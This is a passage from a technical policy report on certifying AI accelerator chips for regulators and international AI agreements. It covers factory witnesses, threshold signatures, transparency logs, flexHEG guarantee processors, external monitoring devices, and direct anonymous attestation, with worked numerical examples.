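A regulator must be able to discover when the manufacturer's list of keys is wrong. Otherwise, even a regulator with the right motives could end up copying the list into its own certificates, which would add nothing.

**Witnesses.** A witness is most useful at the point in the factory where the public key leaves the chip, since a later check cannot easily tell a genuine key from a substitute. A witness there cannot see what happens in transit. To detect tampering in transit, Apple photographs each server's components before sealing it and checks the server again on arrival. An authority could do the same if it kept its own copy of the photographs and had its own staff compare them with the server. If the manufacturer will not admit witnesses, the authority can connect its own equipment to each chip on delivery, but it then has to trust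 the factory for everything earlier.

**Destructive inspection.** Some alterations show up only when a laboratory opens a chip and examines it under a microscope, which ruins the chip, so the authority can inspect only a sample. If a share *f* of a large batch is altered and the laboratory opens *n* chips at random, the chance that it opens at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a developer receives 10,000 accelerators and 100 are altered, opening 300 gives the laboratory a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If only 10 are altered, the chance falls to 26%. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread alteration than alteration of a few chips. The authority must pick the samples itself. It also needs the manufacturer's design files for comparison, because if every chip had the same change, the samples would all look alike.

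**Firmware source code.** The authority needs to check that the source code it reads matches the firmware on the chip, because the manufacturer could show one version and ship another. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, so the authority can compile the code itself and compare hashes with the firmware on the chip. If not, the authority could watch the manufacturer compile the code, or study the compiled file, which is slower. For Private Cloud Compute, Apple promised to publish the compiled files of every production release but only part of the source code.

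Manufacturers will resist handing over source code. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes a possible compromise in which trusted software, perhaps an AI agent, reviews the code inside a protected environment and issues a signed result without revealing the code. This would be faster than human review, but the authority would have to trust the reviewing software and the chip it runs on. If the same manufacturer made that chip, the authority would be relying on the company it was checking.

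Apple's arrangement is a reasonable model for protecting the signing hardware. Apple keeps the hardware offline, has members of three teams attend each signing session, and checks for certificates issued at any other time. A public authority should draw the teams from separate organisations, so that they don't all answer to one chief executive as Apple's do.

The authority needs people who can read firmware, attack chips physically and inspect factories, and chip makers compete for the same people. Outsiders have little basis for estimating the cost, because SAFE's detailed reports, which state the effort in person-days, usually remain confidential. Issuing certificates should be cheap, since Apple's toolkit can process thousands of servers in a session. Most of the budget would go on inspections and repeated firmware reviews. Those reviews also need a time limit. According to IOActive, Microsoft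 allows at most 12 months between outside audits for a scheme in which it signs other companies' start-up software. An authority could likewise stop certifying a chip model when its last review is too old.

### The missing standards

A regulator cannot require any of this without a precise definition of compliance. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes that operators extend attestation across a whole data centre and combine it with access controls that outsiders can verify and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view. He argues that much of the technology exists, but that governments cannot mandate it or make agreements about it until someone writes exact standards.

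Ruiloba Portilla, with Aarne as mentor, collected 84 such standards from 19 organisations. They cover attestation messages and roots of trust fairly well. Only 12 apply specifically to GPUs, and only one deals with protecting software from attack while it runs. Seven concern the supply chain, and Ruiloba Portilla rated only one of those highly relevant to verification. An authority that wanted a recognised procedure for witnessing manufacture would therefore find little to adopt.

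The procedural gaps are larger than the technical ones. None of the 84 standards specifies how an outside reviewer should examine and approve code. None defines a tamper-evident log of what a server has done, or a way to answer an inspector's question from such a log without revealing the rest of it. SAFE partly fills the code review gap for firmware, but it lets the device maker choose the reviewer and decide whether to publish.

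These findings come from a first survey and are not settled. Ruiloba Portilla found the standards by querying AI research tools, classified them using AI tools whose output a human checked, and judged their adequacy by putting questions to AI models. This kind of search can miss a standard, so a finding of "none" is less certain than the counts. The GPU figure also overstates the gap, because another 47 of the standards are not tied to any kind of chip and may cover GPUs. The conclusion that verification will for now reach only the processors around the GPU is too strong for identity and firmware, since NVIDIA's GPUs have attested to both since 2023. But they use NVIDIA's own procedure, and a public authority that certified chips from several manufacturers would have to negotiate access and methods with each one.

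## How to divide the issuer's power among several parties

Even a national authority with good laboratories is a single organisation, so one theft, bribe or ministerial order may be enough to produce a false certificate. Sharing its power among several parties can remove this weakness, but people use "distributed" for three different designs, and one of them makes forgery easier.

| Design | What a forger needs | What blocks an honest certificate |
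|---|---|---|
| Any one of *n* issuers suffices | Control of any one issuer | Refusal by all *n* |
| At least *k* of *n* issuers must sign | Control of *k* issuers | Refusal by *n* − *k* + 1 issuers |
| One issuer signs, and a public log records every certificate | Control of the issuer, and nobody who recognises the false entry | Refusal by the issuer or the log's operators |

If *k* of *n* issuers must sign each certificate, it takes *k* issuers to forge one and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one, so raising *k* makes forgery harder but blocking easier. For example, if four of five must sign, forgery requires four issuers, but any two can stop all certification by refusing to sign.

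### Threshold signing

The simplest way to involve several issuers is to collect a separate signature from each. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives pseudocode that does this for firmware updates. The device stores the public keys of *n* approved signers and computes a hash of the new firmware. It then goes through the signatures, skipping any from an unknown signer or from one it has already counted, and accepts the update once it has found *k* valid ones. A verifier could check certificates the same way. It would need to skip duplicates too, because otherwise one issuer could sign three times and be counted as three issuers.

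With this method, every verifier must store *n* root keys. Threshold signing needs only one, because the issuers jointly produce a single ordinary signature. It relies on a way of splitting a secret that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If any three of five issuers should be able to sign, their shares come from the curve f(*x*) = *sk* + *ax* + *bx*², where *sk* is the private key and *a* and *b* are random numbers. Issuer number *i* receives f(*i*) as its share. Three points determine the curve, so any three issuers could work out *sk* from their shares. Two issuers could not narrow it down, because every possible key fits some curve through their two points.

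For example, if *sk* is 7, *a* is 4 and *b* is 2, the five shares are 13, 23, 37, 55 and 77. Issuers 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results, which gives 39 − 69 + 37 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

Threshold signing lets the issuers sign without reassembling the key. If they reassembled it, a thief could steal it from the computer they used. For Schnorr signatures, a common type, the steps are as follows.

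1. The five issuers generate their shares jointly, so that nobody ever holds *sk*, and publish the matching public key *pk*.
2. Each issuer receives the proposed certificate *m* and checks for itself that the key in it belongs to a genuine chip.
3. Three issuers that are satisfied each choose a secret random number *rᵢ* and publish a value computed from it. They combine the three published values into one, *R*.
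4. Each of the three computes *c* = Hash(*R*, *pk*, *m*).
5. Each returns *sᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *c* × *wᵢ* × f(*i*), where *wᵢ* is its weight.
6. Anyone can add up the three results. The weighted shares add up to *sk*, so the total is *s* = *r* + *c* × *sk*, where *r* is the sum of the three random numbers. A single issuer that held *sk* would produce a signature of exactly this form, and a verifier checks it against *pk* in the usual way.

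Working protocols such as FROST add protection against a dishonest signer who takes part in many sessions at once.

The finished signature does not show which three issuers took part. An inspector who discovers a false certificate will want to know, so separate signatures may suit inspections better despite the extra root keys. Even with separate signatures, a party would find it hard to prove that it did not sign something. According to *Technical Options*, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key, whereas it can easily prove that it did sign.

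Step 2 matters more than the mathematics. If the issuers sign whatever the manufacturer sends them, the arrangement protects against a thief who steals one or two shares but not against a manufacturer that submits a false key.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log leaves signing to one issuer but lets everyone see what it has signed.

1. The issuer sends each certificate to the log's operator, who returns a signed receipt promising to add it within a fixed time.
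2. The operator hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single top hash remains. A change to any certificate would change the top hash.
3. The operator regularly signs and publishes the top hash.
4. A verifier can ask for proof that the log contains a particular certificate. The proof consists of the neighbouring hashes on the way from that certificate to the top. In a log of ten million certificates, 24 hashes are enough.
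5. Anyone can also ask for proof that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order. This exposes an operator who deletes or rewrites an entry.
6. Monitors, who may be anyone, read the new entries and look for false ones.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing one to the inspector and the other to everyone else. People can detect this deception by comparing the top hashes they have received. Requiring every certificate to appear in logs run by different operators makes the deception harder.

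A log cannot stop an issuer from signing a false certificate, so its value depends on whether anyone would recognise one. A website's owner can spot false certificates for the site because they know which ones they ordered. A fake accelerator has no such owner, and its log entry looks like any other. The manufacturer could compare the log with its production records, but that would not help if the manufacturer had certified the fake itself. An outside monitor would need an independent count of the chips that left the factory. If the log held 100,400 certificates for 100,000 chips, the monitor would know that something was wrong, but not which entries were false.

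### A calculation with five issuers

Suppose five bodies certify accelerators, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of gaining control of each one over a year. If verifiers accept a certificate from any of the five, the attacker needs to control only one to forge certificates. The chance of controlling at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, which is more than four times the risk with a single issuer.

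If three of the five parties must sign, the attacker needs to control at least three. The chance of that is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%.

Honest applicants also need all five issuers to be working. If each is available 99% of the time, all five are available at once 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, of the time. That would delay new certificates on about one day in 20, while certificates already issued would keep working. An operator that waits weeks for delivery could probably accept this delay, but would find a deliberate refusal much harder to accept because it can last for years.

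The calculation so far assumes that issuers fail independently. But all five may rely on the manufacturer's list of keys inside genuine chips. Suppose there is a 2% chance that this list contains false keys. If it does, all five issuers would certify the fakes in good faith. With three signatures required, the chance of a successful forgery becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%.

| Rule | Chance of forgery, independent failures only | Chance of forgery with a 2% risk of false vendor data | Availability of new certificates |
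|---|---|---|---|
| A single issuer | 5% | 6.9% | 99% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 24.2% | Almost 100% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 2.1% | Over 99.99% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 95.1% |

Requiring three of the five signatures is still worthwhile because it cuts the risk from 6.9% to 2.1%, but requiring all five gains almost nothing more. Halving the risk of false vendor data would cut the three-of-five risk to about 1.1%, so once a few issuers share the signing, money is better spent on witnesses in the factory than on more signatures.

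Issuers can also fail together for other reasons. A faulty code library like the one in Infineon's security chips would weaken the keys of every issuer that used it, and five issuers in one country are all subject to the same government. The percentages here are invented, and nobody has good data on how often such failures happen, but a group of issuers can never be safer than whatever they all depend on.

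### Two systems in use

Certificate Transparency, the best-known log, records website certificates. Browsers accept dozens of issuers, and almost any of them can certify any site, so the web has the weakness of the any-one design. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, obtained false certificates for Google's sites, among others. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency, and the IETF published the specification as RFC 6962 in 2013. Google's Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018, normally with receipts from at least two logs.

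This system separates monitoring from issuing. Several organisations run the logs, and anyone can monitor them. Each issuer still certifies sites on its own authority and revokes its own certificates, while a few browser makers decide which issuers and logs their browsers accept.

Matter, a standard that lets smart-home devices from different manufacturers work together, is closer to the accelerator problem because its certificates identify hardware. Each device leaves the factory with its own private key and a certificate that chains to an approved root. When someone installs a lamp, their phone or hub checks the lamp's key much as a verifier checks an accelerator's. It also checks that the Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group behind Matter, has signed a declaration that the product passed certification.

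The list of approved roots is in the Distributed Compliance Ledger, a public database of which several organisations keep identical copies. Several trustees have to approve a new root, so Matter divides the power to admit issuers. But a single issuer, sometimes the manufacturer itself, certifies each device, and the Alliance alone signs the declarations. The ledger also holds manufacturers' product details and the certification status of their software versions, but it does not list individual devices, so if an approved issuer certified a fake lamp, nobody could discover this from the ledger.

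A similar ledger for accelerators would save an inspector from finding and authenticating the roots of NVIDIA, AMD and every other manufacturer separately. But it could not show whether a manufacturer had certified the right keys. A log of device certificates would add some protection if someone had an independent count of chips to compare it with.

### When a rival designed the chips

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the training of very large AI models, and China has to check American data centres full of chips designed by an American company. However many issuers there were, they would all still depend on that company's silicon and on the firmware it signs. The calculation put the risk of false vendor data at 2%, but a Chinese official might put it far higher, because the United States would control the source of that data.

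*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the trusted key out of the AI chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor. It can sign a claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the private key that signs these claims and can also be set to destroy the AI chip.

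The AI chip may stay proprietary, but all sides could examine the guarantee processor's design. An inspector would then need a certificate for the guarantee processor's key instead of the AI chip's. This reduces the vendor's ability to deceive through its own firmware, but the parties must still ensure that the processor monitors everything the AI chip does.

Someone must also vouch for the guarantee processors' keys. *Technical Options* expects the manufacturer would ordinarily supply a table of device keys. For agreements between states, it suggests that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that others can compare them. Separate tables are better than five signatures based on one vendor's list, because each table can be based on a separate observation. A cheat would have to deceive or corrupt every observer to get a false key accepted. One dishonest observer could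 still start a dispute by publishing a mismatched table.

### Who would hold the signing keys

A second set of keys controls the guarantee processor's firmware, and therefore any rules the processor enforces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the main discussion of who should hold these keys. In its basic scheme, the holders are "approvers", probably major states or groups of states. Each approver's public key goes into the guarantee processor during assembly, and the device accepts an update only if every approver has signed it.

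Each update expires after a set time, for example three months, and the device locks down if its operator has not installed a new one by then. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, a majority of them can extend the old one. One state can therefore veto a rule change, but it cannot shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

Aarne and Petrie also consider operating licences, signed permissions without which a chip stops working. They suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so switching off someone's chips would effectively require all of those states to agree. Accepting any one signature is the worst rule for certifying identity, where the danger is forgery, but it works well when the danger is a wrongful shutdown. The drawback is that a state in the group could keep licensing its own chips no matter how it used them.

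They also examine a voting system in which *k* of *n* votes are enough to change the rules. A state with too few votes to block a change couldn't stop the others from slowing down a type of chip that it mainly used, so Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to insist on a veto. They suggest that smaller states could share one as a bloc. More vetoes make abuse less likely, but they also slow decisions and prevent any new rule from being stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

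All of this assumes that nobody installs the wrong keys at assembly or alters the processor. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of the major blocs on site at every production facility. A party other than the manufacturer would test each guarantee processor at a randomly assigned facility. Laboratories would then examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000 in detail. That would give a 63% chance of catching a cheat who altered 1,000 devices, but only about a 5% chance of catching one who altered 50. A single altered device may be enough to steal a powerful model, so Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices to customers at random, making it hard for a cheat to obtain the altered ones.

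### How rivals could agree on a design

An open design can still contain a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They see three ways to reassure a suspicious government. Experts from all sides could review an existing open-source security chip design, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. The states could also design a new processor together and make each other justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors' outputs differed.

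The paired design applies the *k*-of-*n* rule in hardware and requires both processors to agree. A backdoor in one would do little to help forge a claim unless the other had a matching fault. A third country could trust the pair without trusting either bloc, as long as it believed that the two would not collude. But either bloc could stop the accelerator by making its own processor disagree. *Technical Options* raises the possibility of using three processors that vote, so that a single faulty one could not decide the outcome.

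Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison between the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They also suggest that each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would then want them to be hard to open. They reject this swap for the guarantee processor, because a deliberate flaw there could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

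### Devices outside the chip

States could avoid much of this by attaching separate monitoring devices to existing accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, called layers, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. The RAND working paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
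|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | The chip's own signed records | The checking side may distrust the chip's supply chain |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical readings, combined with re-running samples of the declared work | Estimates are imprecise, and some technical problems remain unsolved |
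| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Attestation certificates for accelerators belong to the first layer. Even a perfectly forged certificate would not change the power use of a developer's chips, and an engineer who knew about the forgery could still report it. The layers therefore share fewer causes of failure than five issuers that use one vendor list. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They class flexHEG with the network taps because its guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip.

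Baker and colleagues would make the outside devices acceptable to both sides by using the same simple, open design everywhere. The inspected state could scan the devices, watch their manufacture and limit what they transmit. The inspecting state could use a supply chain it trusts and later open a random sample of the enclosures to look for tampering.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and proposes a system that doesn't need any digital chip trusted by both sides. If China were checking an American data centre, the system would work roughly like this.

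1. A Chinese-built tap on the data centre's network computes hashes of the traffic and sends out only the hashes.
2. A glass splitter copies the tap's output to the American side, which computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. If the tap tried to send out anything else, the two would differ.
3. The American side keeps the original data. Later, China picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
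4. The data goes into a sealed environment inside the data centre, where each side has its own computers. Each side checks the data against the hashes, repeats the AI computation and decides whether it broke the rules.
5. A result comes out only if the two sides' computers agree. If they do not, an investigation begins.

Both sides need to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, and a splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass. China could certify the key in its own tap, so the two governments would not have to agree on an issuer. But each side's computers can block a result, and a rigged machine could return a mismatched result to leak one bit of information. Cankaya would therefore set a limit on such faults in advance.

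### Cost, time and hidden flaws

The two approaches differ most over whether rivals can ever trust the same processor. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to trying to make this possible. He points out that researchers have built a hardware trojan (a hidden malicious change to a chip) by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and by his account they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

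This is a serious objection to a single shared guarantee processor, because the detailed imaging that Aarne and Petrie rely on might miss such a change. It is a weaker objection to paired processors from rival blocs, since a hidden flaw in one would not make the other agree. The enclosure is a problem in both designs. *Technical Options* says a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, though at an unknown cost per device. An accelerator's enclosure must also let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits spread over a chip, but creates a single point of failure.

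Cankaya's system avoids these difficulties but needs guards, cameras or sensors at every site for as long as it runs. This counts less against it because Aarne and Petrie also expect random on-site inspections, at least until enclosures improve. Whether the system would work is a bigger concern. The paper is a draft that includes a request for corrections, and it does not explain how the parties would set the system up securely. Nor does it show that they could account for all the traffic leaving a real data centre, much of which has nothing to do with AI computation.

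*Technical Options* estimates that an outside research effort of $10 million to $100 million could produce a working flexHEG, including 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor. Deployment could follow in two to four years if the system proved easy to add to existing hardware. The paper dates from April 2025 and aims for large-scale deployment by 2027, so even a project that began at once would have had almost no time to spare. If manufacturers had to build the system into new accelerators instead, those would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds more generally that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

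The research budget is small beside the cost of the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicate guarantee processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the system they protect. Cankaya wants the whole monitoring system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but gives no worked estimate. Both would be cheap compared with replacing accelerators whose built-in security had failed, which Baker and colleagues price at $120 billion for four million H100s. Precise measurements might require one outside device for every accelerator, or millions in all. One per rack would be cheaper but would leave more room for hidden work.

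If two rivals needed an agreement within a year or two, outside devices would be the better choice, because they could be attached to accelerators already in use. FlexHEG could replace some of them later if its enclosures withstood serious attacks. Even simple taps would take time to build and test, so at first the rivals would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which Baker and colleagues consider the easiest layers to use at short notice. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. This protection will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a project.

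## How to keep identity checks from exposing customers

Any check that identifies a chip also reveals something about the company using it. An AI developer may be willing to satisfy an inspector but not want its suppliers or competitors to know how many accelerators it runs. If a certification scheme reveals that number, developers have a legitimate reason to resist it.

### What leaks and who learns it

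An NVIDIA GPU shows the same identity certificate to everyone who checks it. If a regulator and a customer each keep the certificates they receive, they can later compare them and see that they checked the same chips. Someone who collected certificates from several tenants of a cloud company could follow individual GPUs from one tenant to the next.

A device can still be identified after its serial number is removed from the evidence. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, points out that a public key or a certificate's own serial number also identifies a device. A combination of ordinary facts, such as the installed software, the settings and the attached hardware, can identify it too. These facts also help attackers, because a list of firmware versions shows which known flaws to try.

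The operator of an online verifier learns which chip someone is checking and when. NVIDIA's verification service, NRAS, requires an access key, so NVIDIA can probably also tell which customer is asking. A revocation query can reveal the same things because it identifies the certificates being checked. A customer who runs NVIDIA's local verifier keeps the evidence private, but may still reveal the chip to NVIDIA by checking whether its certificate has been revoked.

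A competitor could use an inventory of a developer's chips, listing their number and type, to estimate the largest model the developer could train. A series of inventories would show when the developer was expanding its capacity. Fleet Intelligence reveals more because it also collects utilisation and power data.

The inspector may also learn more than necessary. In the background-check model, where the inspector forwards the evidence to a verifier, the inspector can read and keep all of it unless the chip's owner encrypts it for the verifier. In the passport model, the inspector sees only the verifier's result. Both protections fail if that result repeats the details. An inspector with legal powers could also force a device to disclose information against its interests. *RATS Privacy Framework*, a slide deck by Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, says that the IETF's architecture does not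 account for a verifier or relying party that does this.

### What a separate authority would change

Replacing NVIDIA with a separate authority would mostly change who receives the information.

| Information | Who learns it today | Who would learn it under a separate authority |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's permanent identifier | Anyone who sees its evidence | The same people, and the authority, which enrols the chip |
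| Who checks which chip, and when | NVIDIA, if the customer uses NRAS | The authority, if it runs the verifier |
| Which certificates people ask about | NVIDIA | The authority, and NVIDIA if the verifier also checks NVIDIA's certificates |
| The size of a developer's inventory | NVIDIA, for its own chips | The authority, possibly for every manufacturer's chips |

A separate regulatory authority would remove a commercial conflict of interest. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that compete with one another and runs a large cloud fleet of its own, so it could profit from knowing how customers use their GPUs. The authority would have no commercial use for that information. But if it certified chips from every manufacturer, it would know more about each developer than NVIDIA does today, and so would anyone who stole its records. It would therefore need privacy protections at least as much as a manufacturer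 does.

### Temporary identities from a privacy authority

The designers of the TPM security chip faced the same problem more than 20 years ago. Each TPM has a permanent key that its manufacturer has certified. If the TPM used this key for every attestation, websites and employers could link everything its owner did. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes two remedies, and Camenisch helped invent the second.

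The first relies on a privacy certificate authority, an intermediary that knows the permanent keys of all genuine TPMs.

1. The TPM generates a new, temporary key pair.
2. It sends the temporary public key to the privacy authority and uses its permanent key to show that the request is genuine.
3. The authority looks up the permanent key in its list and certifies the temporary one.
4. The TPM attests with the temporary key, and the verifier sees only the authority's certificate for that key.

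If the TPM uses a different temporary key for each verifier, the verifiers cannot match their records. The authority can still exclude a stolen permanent key by deleting it from the list, and it can refuse a TPM that makes a suspicious number of requests.

The authority also knows which temporary key belongs to which TPM. If it colludes with a verifier, or its records leak, the verifier can identify the TPM. Camenisch also objects that a privacy authority has to answer requests constantly, yet must be as secure as an ordinary certificate authority, which can keep its signing key offline. A chip could ease this problem by collecting a batch of temporary certificates in advance, but the authority's records would be just as sensitive.

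Being able to link a certificate to a specific chip may be an advantage for inspections. A regulator acting as the privacy authority could give a foreign inspector certificates that hide the chips' identities, then identify a particular chip if a court ordered it to. This works only if both the developer and the inspector trust the regulator.

### Membership without a name

The second remedy removes the need to trust an intermediary with this knowledge. Putting the same private key in every genuine chip would also make the chips indistinguishable, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could then pass off fakes as genuine.

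Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published in 2004, gives each chip its own secret but lets it prove that it belongs to a group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. The Trusted Computing Group adopted DAA for version 1.2 of the TPM specification.

At enrolment, the chip chooses a secret number *f*. The issuer checks the chip's permanent key and then signs *f* without seeing it, because the chip sends *f* in a disguised form. When the chip later attests, it proves that it holds the issuer's signature on some secret, without revealing either the secret or the signature. It also sends a pseudonym,

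*N* = *ζ^f* mod *Γ*,

where *Γ* is a large prime number, "mod" means the remainder after dividing by it, and *ζ* (zeta) is a number computed from the name of a scope. A scope can be one inspection, one customer or one day. Within a scope, a chip always produces the same pseudonym. In another scope it produces a different one.

Small numbers show the effect. Suppose *Γ* is 23, the scope "March" gives *ζ* = 2 and the scope "June" gives *ζ* = 3.

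| Chip | Pseudonym in March | Pseudonym in June |
|---|---|---|
| Secret *f* = 3 | 2³ = 8 | 3³ = 27, remainder 4 |
| Secret *f* = 7 | 2⁷ = 128, remainder 13 | 3⁷ = 2,187, remainder 2 |

An inspector who sees the pseudonym 8 twice in March knows that one chip answered twice. To match March's 8 with June's 4, the inspector would have to find the secret or solve a closely related problem. With numbers this small, trying every secret takes seconds. In Camenisch's example parameters, *Γ* has 1,632 binary digits and the secret has about 208, and nobody knows a practical way to match the pseudonyms at that size.

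The chip must also prove that it computed the pseudonym from its real secret. For example, the chip whose secret is 3 must prove that it used that secret to compute its March pseudonym, 8.

1. The chip picks a random number, say *r* = 5, and sends 2⁵ mod 23, which is 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say *c* = 4.
3. The chip returns *s* = *r* − *c* × *f* = 5 − 12 = −7. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when the modulus is 23, so the chip can add 11 and send 4.
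4. The verifier computes 2^*s* × *N*^*c* = 2⁴ × 8⁴ mod 23. The result is 9, which matches the chip's first message.

A device that did not know *f* could pass only by guessing the challenge, and the random *r* keeps the verifier from computing *f* from *s*. The proof about the issuer's signature uses the same *r*, *c* and *s*, so the secret behind the pseudonym must be the one the issuer signed. In practice, the chip computes the challenge by hashing its first message with the verifier's nonce, which saves a round of messages. The chip can use this procedure to authenticate a temporary attestation key, which then signs the evidence as usual.

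### What can go wrong with anonymous attestation

In direct anonymous attestation, the issuer learns a chip's permanent identity at enrolment but cannot recognise the chip's later proofs. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* that an issuer and a verifier would gain nothing by colluding. As a result, whether the issuer is the manufacturer or a separate service matters less for privacy. The choice matters just as much for preventing forgery, because a dishonest issuer could still enrol fake chips.

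The anonymity depends on the size of the group. All the chips in a group share one public key, and a proof of membership in a group of only ten chips would narrow the search to those ten. A dishonest issuer could identify a single chip by giving it its own group key. Developers could guard against this by comparing the group keys they receive or by requiring issuers to publish them in a transparency log.

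Anonymity also depends on the software around the chip. A TPM is slow, so the original design leaves much of the calculation to the host computer, and a corrupt host can always break the anonymity by adding a name to each message. A developer that runs its own servers can accept this because the anonymity protects the developer, but a tenant who wanted to stay anonymous would have to trust the cloud company.

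Researchers also found flaws in the scheme itself. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007) showed how corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy. Their *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (2012) used automated reasoning to find a weakness in the original 2004 protocol that an attacker could exploit just by listening. They repaired the protocol and showed that the new version met their definition of privacy. Such a fault can evidently go unnoticed for years in a published standard, so an authority should not design its own protocol.

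Revocation is harder than with ordinary certificates because a verifier cannot look up an anonymous chip. If someone extracts a chip's secret and it becomes public, every verifier can compute the pseudonym that the secret would produce and reject any match. This check does not work while the thief keeps the secret private. Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID, a related scheme, also lets verifiers list suspicious signatures and require each chip to prove that it made none of them.

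Anonymous attestation did not suit some customers of Intel's original SGX service. The IETF draft by Birkholz and colleagues, which fits direct anonymous attestation (DAA) into the standard attestation roles, expired on 3 September 2026 during the working group's final review, according to the IETF's records. NVIDIA's GPUs attest with individual certificates, so they would need new firmware to use DAA. A server's TPM might already support DAA, but counting TPMs would give the number of servers rather than accelerators.

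### Proving 1,000 chips without serial numbers

Suppose a developer has to show an inspector that it has at least 1,000 genuine accelerators but does not want to reveal which ones. Assume that the chips support DAA and that an independent issuer has enrolled them.

1. The inspector chooses a scope name, such as "National inspection, March 2027", and sends each chip a fresh nonce.
2. Each chip computes its pseudonym for that scope. It returns the pseudonym with a proof that it belongs to the group, and signed evidence of its firmware.
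3. The inspector checks the 1,000 proofs and counts the different pseudonyms.

If the developer had only 900 chips and made 100 of them answer twice, all 1,000 proofs would be valid, but the inspector would count only 900 pseudonyms.

This works only if the issuer allows each chip just one secret. A chip that enrolled twice with different secrets would have two pseudonyms in the same scope and count as two chips. DAA lets the issuer prevent this by having the chip provide a pseudonym based on the issuer's name during enrolment, which the issuer can compare with earlier ones from the same permanent key. An inspector should therefore ask how the issuer treats repeat enrolments. In Camenisch's version, an issuer can safely enrol only about 20 to 30 chips at a time, so a thousand chips would need between 34 and 50 batches.

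How much the inspector can learn depends on the scope. If each developer has its own scope, two developers could forward the inspector's messages to the same 200 chips, and the inspector would count those chips twice. Using one scope for all inspections in March would expose the overlap. If the inspector used the same scope again in June, it could see how many of March's chips were still responding, but it could also follow each chip's pseudonym over time. The developer's software should refuse any scope name that the two sides have not agreed on. Otherwise, an inspector and a customer could secretly use the same name and match their records.

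With full anonymity, the inspector cannot match individual chips to sales records. If NVIDIA's records show that it sold the developer 1,200 GPUs and only 1,000 respond, the inspector can see that the count is 200 short but cannot tell which GPUs are missing. The inspector also cannot tell whether the 1,000 are among those NVIDIA sold to this developer, since they could be borrowed or smuggled. An inspector needs that information to find diverted chips, so full anonymity is better suited to checking that a developer has a minimum number of chips than to an export audit.

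A partial solution is for the issuer to sign more facts about each chip. Camenisch explains that an issuer can sign further attributes along with the secret and that the chip can later reveal only some of them. The issuer might add the chip's model or country of sale, which would let the developer prove that it had 1,000 chips sold in Malaysia without identifying any of them. But each added fact makes the group of possible chips smaller, and the country of sale is of little use once a chip has changed hands.

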